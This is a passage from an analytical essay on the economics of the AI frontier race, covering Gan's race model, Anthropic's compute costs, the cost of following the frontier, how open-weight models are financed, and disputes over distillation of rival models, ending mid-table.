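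In Gan's model, a fixed lag can come to matter more as AI speeds up research. With the same computing power, research using the most advanced AI is ten times as fast as at the start. At full speed, the first half of the progress takes about 15 of the race's 18 months and the second half about three.

The next table applies Gan's formulas to a follower that takes exactly the same path four months later. Progress is the share of the whole distance covered so far.

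| Months since the leader started | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 3% | 7 |
| 12 | 29% | 15% | 15 |
| 18 | 100% | 41% | 59 |

The lag stays at four months, but the gap in capability grows eightfold. When the leader finishes, the follower hasn't yet reached the halfway point. Free copies of anything from the second half would appear only after the leader had finished, so they could not remove the profit from that half while the leader was still working through it.

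Gan's contest function gives a four-month lead the same value whether the follower is slightly or far behind in capability. If the larger gap brought lasting control of a market, or military power, the 40 percent chance in the earlier table would be much too low.

Free models could also limit the leader's advantage by helping followers with their own research. Suppose a leader's private model lets it work 50 percent faster than it could without AI. In a year it makes 18 months' worth of ordinary progress. A follower with no AI help makes 12 months' worth and falls another six months behind. If a slightly older free model lets the follower work 30 percent faster, it makes 15.6 months' worth and falls only another 2.4 months behind. The lead still grows, but slowly enough that more companies stay close enough to keep racing.

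That would leave less time for caution at the most dangerous stage. At full speed, Gan places three quarters of the total danger in the second half of the capability range, which takes about three months. The developer in Bostrom's example needed six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI. With a four-month lead, it could not finish before a follower caught up, and closed rivals might be only weeks behind.

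## What it costs to lead and to follow

A company that stays four months behind the frontier still has to pay to get there. If that is cheap, many companies can do it and free models will keep appearing, but if it is expensive, free models depend on a few backers who may lose interest. Anthropic's recent figures suggest that training compute, the computing operations that go into producing one model, does not account for most of a frontier developer's spending, although people often assume it does.

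### Where a leader's money goes

A frontier developer's four main costs are the final training run, research experiments, serving, and staff. The final training run produces the model the developer releases. Research experiments are the smaller and abandoned runs that teach its researchers how to set up the final one. Serving means running the finished model for users.

Anthropic published its accounts for the third quarter of 2026 shortly before its initial public offering. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue was $17.0 billion and the operating loss was $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million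 the quarter before. Operating costs were therefore about $17.5 billion, and compute accounted for about 57 percent of them.

Final training runs probably accounted for a small part of spending on compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The total covers every stage of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

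An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $140 million, or 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. Some stages of training use chips less efficiently, but even at four times the price, the run would cost less than 6 percent of that quarter's compute spending. The largest models may have needed more operations. One commenter on backslashN's post supposes 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, which would cost about $420 million on the same assumptions.

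Experiments cost much more than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and $2 billion to serving models to users. The final training runs of the models it released made up a minority of the $5 billion.

Anthropic's spending was more evenly divided in 2025. Press figures collected by Epoch AI imply total costs of about $9.7 billion, including about $4.1 billion for training, experiments included. By late 2026 serving had probably become a larger part of the total. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 1,127 percent in a year while its compute and infrastructure costs rose 382 percent, according to *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on the accounts. Revenue comes from serving customers, so serving must have taken a growing share of the chips unless its cost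 per dollar of sales fell sharply.

The exact division depends on how much compute Anthropic uses to earn a dollar. The next table shows three possibilities, with the quarter's compute bill rounded up to $10 billion.

| Assumed serving cost per dollar of revenue | Serving | Left for research | Research share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $5.1 billion | $4.9 billion | 49% |
| $0.40 | $6.8 billion | $3.2 billion | 32% |
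| $0.50 | $8.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 15% |

The first row is close to the 50 percent that Gan assumed for developers racing at full speed. His other assumption, that developers use 5 percent of all compute for safety, looks high. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate for one week, which covers only research compute. If research used half of all Anthropic's compute, safety work used 3 percent of the total.

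### What happens when a leader loses customers

Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all its costs, which seems to support the calming view. But if free models had forced it to cut prices by 10 percent in the third quarter and sales volume had stayed the same, its operating loss would have quadrupled to about $2.3 billion.

Anthropic couldn't have cut its spending on chips quickly, because by the end of September it had signed contracts to buy or rent $895.4 billion of infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, or about $17.5 billion a quarter, which is well above its current compute bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments.

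If a leading developer with contracts like these lost customers to a free model, it would still have to pay for the idle chips. It could rent them out or use them for research. If it used them for research, the free model would speed up that research for a while, even as it reduced the developer's profits. Research would slow later, when the developer had to sign new contracts or raise more money.

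Investors might also cover the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anyone who invests on this scale must expect large profits later. Free models would reduce funding only if they changed that expectation, and one or two bad quarters might not be enough to change it.

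### Ideas spread more easily than chips

Kaplan argues that recent gains in capabilities have come more from better algorithms than from extra compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from his data. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, so most of the improvement must have come from the later stages, in which the model practises tasks.

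Followers benefit because ideas are hard to keep private. A researcher can publish a method or take it to a new employer, and a competitor can sometimes guess it from the finished product. Using a known method also takes much less compute than finding it, since the leader also had to run the experiments that failed. This is consistent with Kaplan's view that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because the search for better algorithms requires compute and a follower can skip much of that search.

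Some methods stay private. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If he is right, a competitor trying to match a Claude model from the same month would need more operations than Anthropic used. Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures, though, so its belief is an informed guess.

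### How fast catching up gets cheaper

By one of several estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI). At that rate, a capability that took 6 × 10^25 operations to reach would take 10^25 a year later.

A December 2025 analysis on LessWrong produced much larger figures for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, it took the smallest amount of compute that had reached that level by each date and measured how fast that amount fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgement was about 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which shows how little data each estimate was based on.

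One critic objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the results. Their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model would look like a huge improvement by comparison. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic accepted that the objection had been too strong. Another objection still stands, which is that later developers are more likely to have tuned their models to the benchmarks, making the fall in compute look faster than it is.

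The estimates also measure different things. The LessWrong figures are for catching up with a capability that already exists, where a follower can copy methods and train on another model's outputs. They don't show how fast a leader's own methods improve. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. According to the essay, some methods save more when a developer uses more compute. In one experiment, the modern transformer design was 6 times as efficient as an older design at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale. A follower with little compute might therefore get less of the saving.

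If the compute needed falls by a factor F each year, the saving after m months is

saving = F^(m/12)

If the training compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 1.8 in four months. A 16-fold annual fall gives a factor of 2.5, and a 60-fold fall gives 3.9. A company that waits four months can therefore match the model with between a quarter and just over half of the original training compute.

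To stay four months behind, a follower has to keep spending more, because the leader's budget keeps growing. Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending is increasing about fourfold a year, or 1.6-fold every four months. If spending on each new model grows at the same rate, the follower is matching a model made when the leader's budget was smaller, and is using better methods than the leader used to make it.

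| Annual fall in compute needed | Saving after four months | Follower's training budget as a share of the leader's current one |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.8 times | 35% |
| 16-fold | 2.5 times | 25% |
| 60-fold | 3.9 times | 16% |

The share stays the same from year to year, so the follower's budget also has to grow fourfold a year. Staying a constant distance behind the frontier therefore gets more expensive every year, even though any one model soon becomes cheap to match. The assumed growth rate may be too high, because Kaplan's disclosure suggests that spending on training runs has grown more slowly than total spending.

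Comparing two actual models provides a rough check. A common rule estimates a language model's training compute as six operations per token for each parameter used to process that token. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens in total, so by this rule its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is roughly ten times as large, but it is speculative because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or the amount of training data.

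K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5. Over that time, a sixfold annual fall would reduce the cost by a factor of 2.4 and a 60-fold fall by a factor of 7.7, so neither fully explains a tenfold difference. K2.5 may have been somewhat weaker than GPT-5, the guess for GPT-5's cost may be too high, or Moonshot may have trained more cheaply than most companies.

The most famous low training cost is DeepSeek's. Taboga reports an estimate of $5.576 million for the base model beneath R1, and about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that turned it into a reasoning model. He compares these with estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But the $5.576 million leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and a company with $6 million could pay for only one attempt to repeat the work, with nothing left for salaries. Other analysts have also questioned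 DeepSeek's figures.

### Copying a drug, a kernel and a model

Followers in the drug industry save far more. Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated in 2020 that a company spends a median of $985 million to bring a new medicine to the US market, including the cost of failed trials and of tying up money for years. In 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission put the cost of developing an ordinary generic at $1 million to $5 million. By those estimates, developing a generic costs between about a thousandth and a two-hundredth as much as developing a new medicine.

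Most of this difference comes from the law, which lets a generic company rely on the originator's costly proof that the drug works. But even when another company has already trained a similar model, an AI developer must pay to train its own or start from weights that someone else has released.

Copies of biological medicines are closer to the AI case. Their makers cannot see the originator's production process, so they must develop their own. The Federal Trade Commission estimated in the same 2009 report that this would cost $100 million to $200 million. It expected few companies to try and prices to fall by only 10 to 30 percent, although later discounts have often been larger. If followers in AI also face high costs, few companies may offer near-frontier models, and prices may never fall as they did for common pills.

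Linux spread its costs differently, across many contributors. Nearly 2,000 people contribute to a typical kernel release, and most of them change only a small part. One company can write the code that makes its own network card work, another can fix a fault that affects its servers, and each gets something useful even if nobody else contributes that month. A contributor risks a few days' work on a change that may remain useful for decades.

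A training run is much harder to divide. Thousands of chips have to exchange results continually, so they usually sit in one place or a few closely connected ones. Someone has to pay for all of them before anyone knows how good the model will be. Half a training run doesn't produce half of the final model's value to customers. After a year, the finished model will be well behind the frontier.

Volunteers and companies can still share parts of the work. They already exchange training code, data and tests, and small groups have trained models on chips spread across several countries, though these models were far below the frontier. Several companies could also split the cost of one training run, as Google and Amazon share the cost of developing Linux, but they would have reason to only if they stopped competing on models.

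### Every answer costs money

Once Netscape had written its browser, another copy cost almost nothing. AI models are different because each answer takes time on expensive chips. A company that hosts a model with free weights avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it.

Serving a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on one takes about six. Serving therefore matches training in total compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so serving would match training at about 45 trillion. OpenRouter alone handled 58 trillion tokens in one week of July 2026. If a model of R1's size had handled all of them, serving that week's traffic would have taken more operations than training the model did.

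When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded the number of users it could serve, according to Taboga. K3 also produced about 33 tokens a second, less than half the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other hosts can help meet demand, but only if they have enough chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, just storing them would take the memory of 18 H100 chips. Linux, by contrast, ran on a student's PC from the beginning.

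When many hosts offer the same weights, competition can push the price down towards the cost of the chips and electricity needed to serve the model, but not to zero. A shortage of chips can keep the price well above that level. A leader with a large supply of chips then keeps customers who would have preferred the free model, and so keeps more of the reward for leading.

### Who keeps paying for open models

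The company that develops a generic drug also sells it, but with open-weight models, one company can pay for the training and another can sell the service. The second company has no training costs to recover, so it can charge less. This makes open releases hard to finance from sales.

If a developer spends $500 million on research and training, and competition from other hosts limits its profit to 10 cents per million tokens, it would have to sell 5,000 trillion tokens to recover its money. That is about 20 months of OpenRouter's entire traffic at the July 2026 rate, and by then the model would be badly out of date. Moonshot seems to have priced K3 to avoid this, charging $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, several times as much as earlier open-weight models.

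Companies that earn money from a complement to their models have the strongest reason to keep releasing open weights. Amazon rents out computers and has released the weights of its Ergo model. Nvidia also publishes open-weight models, and every host that runs one needs chips. Alibaba sells cloud computing, while Tencent and Xiaomi can put their models into products that have hundreds of millions of users. But Meta had a large business of its own when it kept Muse Spark closed, so having a complement doesn't guarantee that a company will release its weights.

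Specialist developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai depend more on investors, who presumably expect large revenues eventually. Taboga reports that soon after K3 appeared, Moonshot was seeking to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. Shares in Z.ai's parent, Zhipu, fell 35 percent between 15 and 17 July 2026, when Moonshot announced K3, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17 percent. Alibaba and Tencent lost about 1 percent. Other news also moved markets in those days, so K3 may not explain the whole fall. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a free model most harms companies that sell something similar and little else.

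Governments are another possible source of money. In 2025, Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on a national supercomputer, but it was far from the frontier. A state that wanted to stay within a few months of the frontier would have to increase its budget every year, as the table above shows, and would probably want more in return than a calmer race.

If the backers stopped paying, the existing free models would remain available but fall further behind. After a year without a new release, a four-month lag would become 16 months. Leading developers could then charge high prices for longer after each advance. On the calming view, this larger prize would make the race more intense.

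Judging by Gan's model, the result also depends on what the open-weight developers do next. If they leave the frontier, there are fewer competitors, and each remaining one has more reason to hold back. If they keep training models but stop releasing the weights, there are just as many competitors, and they share less of what they learn. Meta did the second when it moved from Llama to Muse Spark, and a company that has already paid for its chips and researchers is more likely to do the same than to leave.

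Rising costs also give the remaining followers more reason to find a cheaper way to train, and one tempting way is to train on the answers a leader's model gives to users.

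## How followers copy leaders through distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. A company that wants its model to write better code might proceed like this:

1. Write thousands of programming tasks and send them to the teacher.
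2. Collect the answers and throw out the bad ones.
3. Train the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, as it would with any other text.

The student then tends to tackle similar tasks the way the teacher did. In an older, stricter form of distillation, the student also learns the probability the teacher gave to every other possible word. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so a rival has to work from the text the model produces. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that some developers also have a strong model grade a weaker one's attempts.

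A team may need relatively few answers from a leading model to train its own. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can save a good answer from an expensive query and reuse it.

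Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about training on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. With some exceptions, OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms are similar.

### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The table includes a rough estimate of the amount of text, based on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

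| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading other answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Using tools, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding, using and coordinating tools |

All this text would have cost between $4 million and $10 million at $25 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's later model Opus 4.8. That is much less than the cost of training a frontier model.

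Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports limits on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in the matter. No court has ruled on its claims. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3, according to Taboga.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of making distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models. The agencies' joint advisory also said that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of about $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

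China's commerce ministry responded that the allegations were groundless and that distillation is a common practice that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add that the advisory offered no evidence.

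The ministry is right that American companies also use distillation. Elon Musk testified on 30 April, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). He first called distillation a general practice among AI companies and then said that xAI had "partly" done it, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training*.

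American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in training its Inkling model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, points out that this was lawful because K2.5 is open, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would have prohibited the same use of their models.

### What a student learns and what it misses

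A modern model learns first by imitating text and later by practising tasks through reinforcement learning. Distillation mainly helps with imitation. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, developers typically use about a million prompts with high-quality answers for the imitation stage, followed by a long process of filtering, practice and polishing. Another model's answers are much less useful for practice, because a model needs to learn from the results of its own attempts.

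Imitation alone can still produce large gains. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3 percent, so most of the gain came from the reasoning in the solutions. Part of that gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. The reasoning added much less on MATH, a harder set, where the model scored 11 percent with answers alone and 12 to 16 percent with worked solutions.

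A student can come close to its teacher on a narrow task. *PassNet* (2026) trained an open-weight Qwen model to rewrite the calculations inside AI programs so that they run faster. It used 3,899 recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing this, with up to 50 rounds per problem. The Qwen model's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, compared with a frontier level of 0.410. Distillation closed about 86 percent of the gap, but only for this kind of work.

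How much of its teacher's performance a student model keeps depends on the student's size and on the test. DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller models distilled from it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME (a difficult maths competition), MATH, and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
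| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| Student | 32 billion | 73% | 94% | 62% |
| Student | 7 billion | 56% | 93% | 49% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 29% | 84% | 34% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores almost as well as R1 on MATH but far below it on the other two tests. The smallest student's 34 percent on GPQA is not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A buyer who relied on one popular test could therefore mistake a distilled model for the equal of the original.

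Students also have trouble copying a system that calls a model many times. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a branching system that called a model 3 to 85 times per problem. More calls almost always improved the teacher but had no clear effect on the student, a small Qwen model. The student never matched the teacher, even with more data, longer training and different mixtures of examples. The difficulty matters commercially because leading developers increasingly sell such systems instead of single answers.

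A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation improved students on most tasks, and that using a better teacher did not reliably help on the others. Lambert reports that teams building fully open models have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers and have often got better results from a smaller one. If so, a follower may not need access to a leader's newest model.

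### Mistakes on long tasks

Taboga argues that copying works worst on long tasks. A student model is trained only on situations its teacher got into. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, and may make more mistakes. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised in situations caused by its own errors and learned to recover from them.

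He illustrates this with a formula. If a student has a chance e of departing from what the teacher would do at each step, and the steps are independent, then over T steps

chance of at least one departure = 1 − (1 − e)^T

If the student has a 1 percent chance of leaving the teacher's path at each step (e = 1 percent), the chance that it leaves at least once is 10 percent over 10 steps, 63 percent over 100 and more than 99 percent over 500. So even a student that copies each step almost perfectly will nearly always leave the teacher's path during a long programming job.

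Taboga assumes that the steps are independent but doesn't test this. Real errors probably cluster, because some jobs are entirely unfamiliar to the student and others are entirely familiar. If the chance of departing is 2 percent per step on half of all jobs and zero on the rest, the average is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one departure in 100 steps falls to 43 percent.

A student model that leaves the teacher's path can still succeed, since there may be another way to finish the task, or the student may correct its mistake. If it departs on 1 percent of steps and recovers nine times in ten, the chance of at least one unrecovered departure in 100 steps is about 10 percent.

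| Assumption | Result over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% chance at every step | 63% chance of a departure |
| 2% on half of jobs, none on the others | 43% chance of a departure |
| 1% at every step, with nine in ten repaired | 10% chance of an unrepaired departure |

The ability to recover from mistakes matters most, and a follower can teach it by having the student model practice tasks itself. The formula therefore gives reason to expect trouble only for a company that copies without training further. GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on AISI's simulated attack than on AISI's short tasks, which weakly supports Taboga's argument.

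### How much of the gap distillation closes

Nobody has a good estimate of how much distillation has helped Chinese or open-weight developers catch up. A convincing test would require training two near-frontier models the same way, except that only one would use a rival's outputs. That would be very expensive, and the experiments above used small models or single tasks.

The best estimate comes from Epoch AI. Based on what it calls "patchy" evidence, it weakly concludes that distillation might let a follower reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, but it doubts the saving is as large as tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so distillation could narrow a gap that large but probably not close it.

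A follower without distillation would get the same threefold saving by waiting about seven months if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, or about five months if it falls 16-fold. These are generous estimates of what distillation adds, because the annual falls may already include some of its benefits.

People close to the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

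DeepSeek's record is the sceptics' main evidence. Sokhansanj observes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's list, yet makes some of China's strongest models. Interconnects called the effect of those 150,000 exchanges on DeepSeek's next model negligible. But Anthropic counted only the use of Claude that it detected, and the September advisory says that DeepSeek also targeted Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models. Volume is also a poor guide to how much distillation helps. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, and that figure is around the top of DeepSeek's range in the table of accusations.

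Followers have also made their own discoveries. DeepSeek trained the reasoning of one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no borrowed examples to start from. This worked, though Beren (2026) concedes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that it was less efficient and somewhat odd. DeepSeek also developed GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning, and a way for models to keep track of long texts using less memory. Beren, whose company distils other models, argues that the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied tasks and grading them reliably, which a follower must do for itself.

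He adds that American developers similarly pay experts in medicine, mathematics and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers could hire experts too, but buying answers from a model is cheaper.

The argument over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to trace a particular advance to its source. In July 2026, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Lambert thinks Fable 5, released 37 days before K3, came out too late to have had any effect as its teacher, though it could help later models. Older Claude models may still have contributed to K3.

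### Copying without a waiting period

A generic drug company may rely on the originator's trials only after a period of exclusivity set by law. AI developers have no such period. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A generic drug company may rely on the original drug's safety evidence because it has shown that its product is equivalent. But a company that distils a model copies abilities without showing equivalence, so the leader's safety tests can't show that the copy is safe. Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Sokhansanj replies that nobody yet knows whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them, and wants CAISI to investigate.

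Existing intellectual property law gives leaders little help, according to Sokhansanj:

- Copyright could cover a model's software, but distillation doesn't copy that. It covers the model's answers only if a human has contributed enough to them.
- Patents cover particular inventions and methods. Training on answers doesn't by itself use a patented one, and the leading developers haven't claimed that it does.
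- Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide, whereas anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers.

The trade secret argument is stronger when someone collects answers on a huge scale. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a US appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a website. But that case involved a private database and alleged copying of code, and Sokhansanj doubts that it applies to distillation.

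Distillation often breaks a developer's terms of service. That is a breach of contract, but since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling it usually isn't enough to violate the federal law against computer fraud. Using false accounts to regain access after the developer has cut it off might violate that law. The law therefore applies much more easily to some of the ways a rival obtains a model's answers than to training on them.

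### The American response

On 22 April 2026, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign companies, mostly Chinese, of copying American models on an industrial scale.

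The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports Kratsios's view that the copies lack the full capabilities of American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds his argument that the copies' abilities may not last as detection improves.

Diplomacy produced little. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its main list of foreign companies subject to export restrictions. On 22 October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance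 for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described another proposal, for a federal standards agency to advise companies on defending themselves.

IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for further measures to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips, and for ways to hold companies accountable. A Just Security article argues that copying without paying for the research, engineering and safety work erodes the economic basis of American leadership.

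Sokhansanj supports prosecuting fraud and helping developers share information about fraudulent accounts, but he opposes giving developers ownership of their models' answers. He argues that developers built those models on published research, open-source software and other people's writing, and that a right to stop others from learning in the same way would concentrate AI in fewer hands. He would also delay stronger measures until someone has measured how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities.

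Defenses can also harm ordinary customers. The September advisory suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### What copying does to the race

Distillation reduces the reward for each advance, because a rival can start collecting answers as soon as a new model goes on sale. A sponsor of the October bill told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation encourages stealing over innovation. The sponsor was complaining about the same effect that the calming view relies on. But the follower still needs time to filter the answers and train on them. In the earlier example with invented costs, an advance paid for itself unless the lead lasted less than a month and a half.

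A follower that depends on a teacher model also can't advance the frontier on its own. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up. Epoch AI considers three ways for a company with little compute to compete, and thinks only faster innovation offers a chance of overtaking the frontier.

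This dependence could matter a great deal if a leader wanted to pause. Suppose a leader's ECI score rises 17 points a year and two followers are each 6 points behind. The independent follower makes all its progress through its own research. The dependent one gains 5 points a year from its own research and the rest by copying, at 2 points a year for every point it trails the leader. Both stay 6 points behind as long as the leader keeps advancing. The table shows what happens if the leader stops for a year.

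| Follower | Catches up after | Ahead at the end of the year by |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 months | 11 points |
| Dependent | 7 months | 2 points |

The developer in Bostrom's example needed six months to make a powerful AI safe. It would have that time if the dependent follower were its only rival, but it would lose its lead to the independent follower before the work was finished. A race in which followers mostly copy therefore gives a cautious leader more time for safety work than the short lag suggests.

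A leader's closest rivals are other closed developers, which don't depend on it, and a follower can switch to another teacher if one stops improving. A student model occasionally surpasses its teacher. Interconnects reports that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. Losing access to a teacher would not necessarily stop a follower. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and milder for large technology companies with their own data.

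Leaders can make their models harder to copy, for example by hiding the reasoning and showing only the answer or a summary. Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably for this reason, and in October 2026 Anthropic introduced new protections for Claude's reasoning. Taboga points out that hiding the reasoning makes copying more expensive but not ordinary use. The defence is only partial, because student models in *The Distillation Game* still learned something from summaries.

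A developer could also sell its best model only to selected customers, or only inside finished products such as a coding assistant. It would then lose business from companies that build on its models, and Interconnects doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling direct access.

A developer's most complete defence against distillation is to keep its best model internal, where rivals can't query it. The developer would lose sales, but it would gain exclusivity like that which the law gives a drug company, except with no fixed end date. Secrecy could also speed up the race, by Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning.

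## What leading developers did after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both were open-weight models near the frontier when they appeared, so they are the closest thing to a direct test of whether free copies reduce racing. The views described so far imply different responses from the leading developers.

| View | Spending on new models | Release speed | Openness |
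|---|---|---|---|
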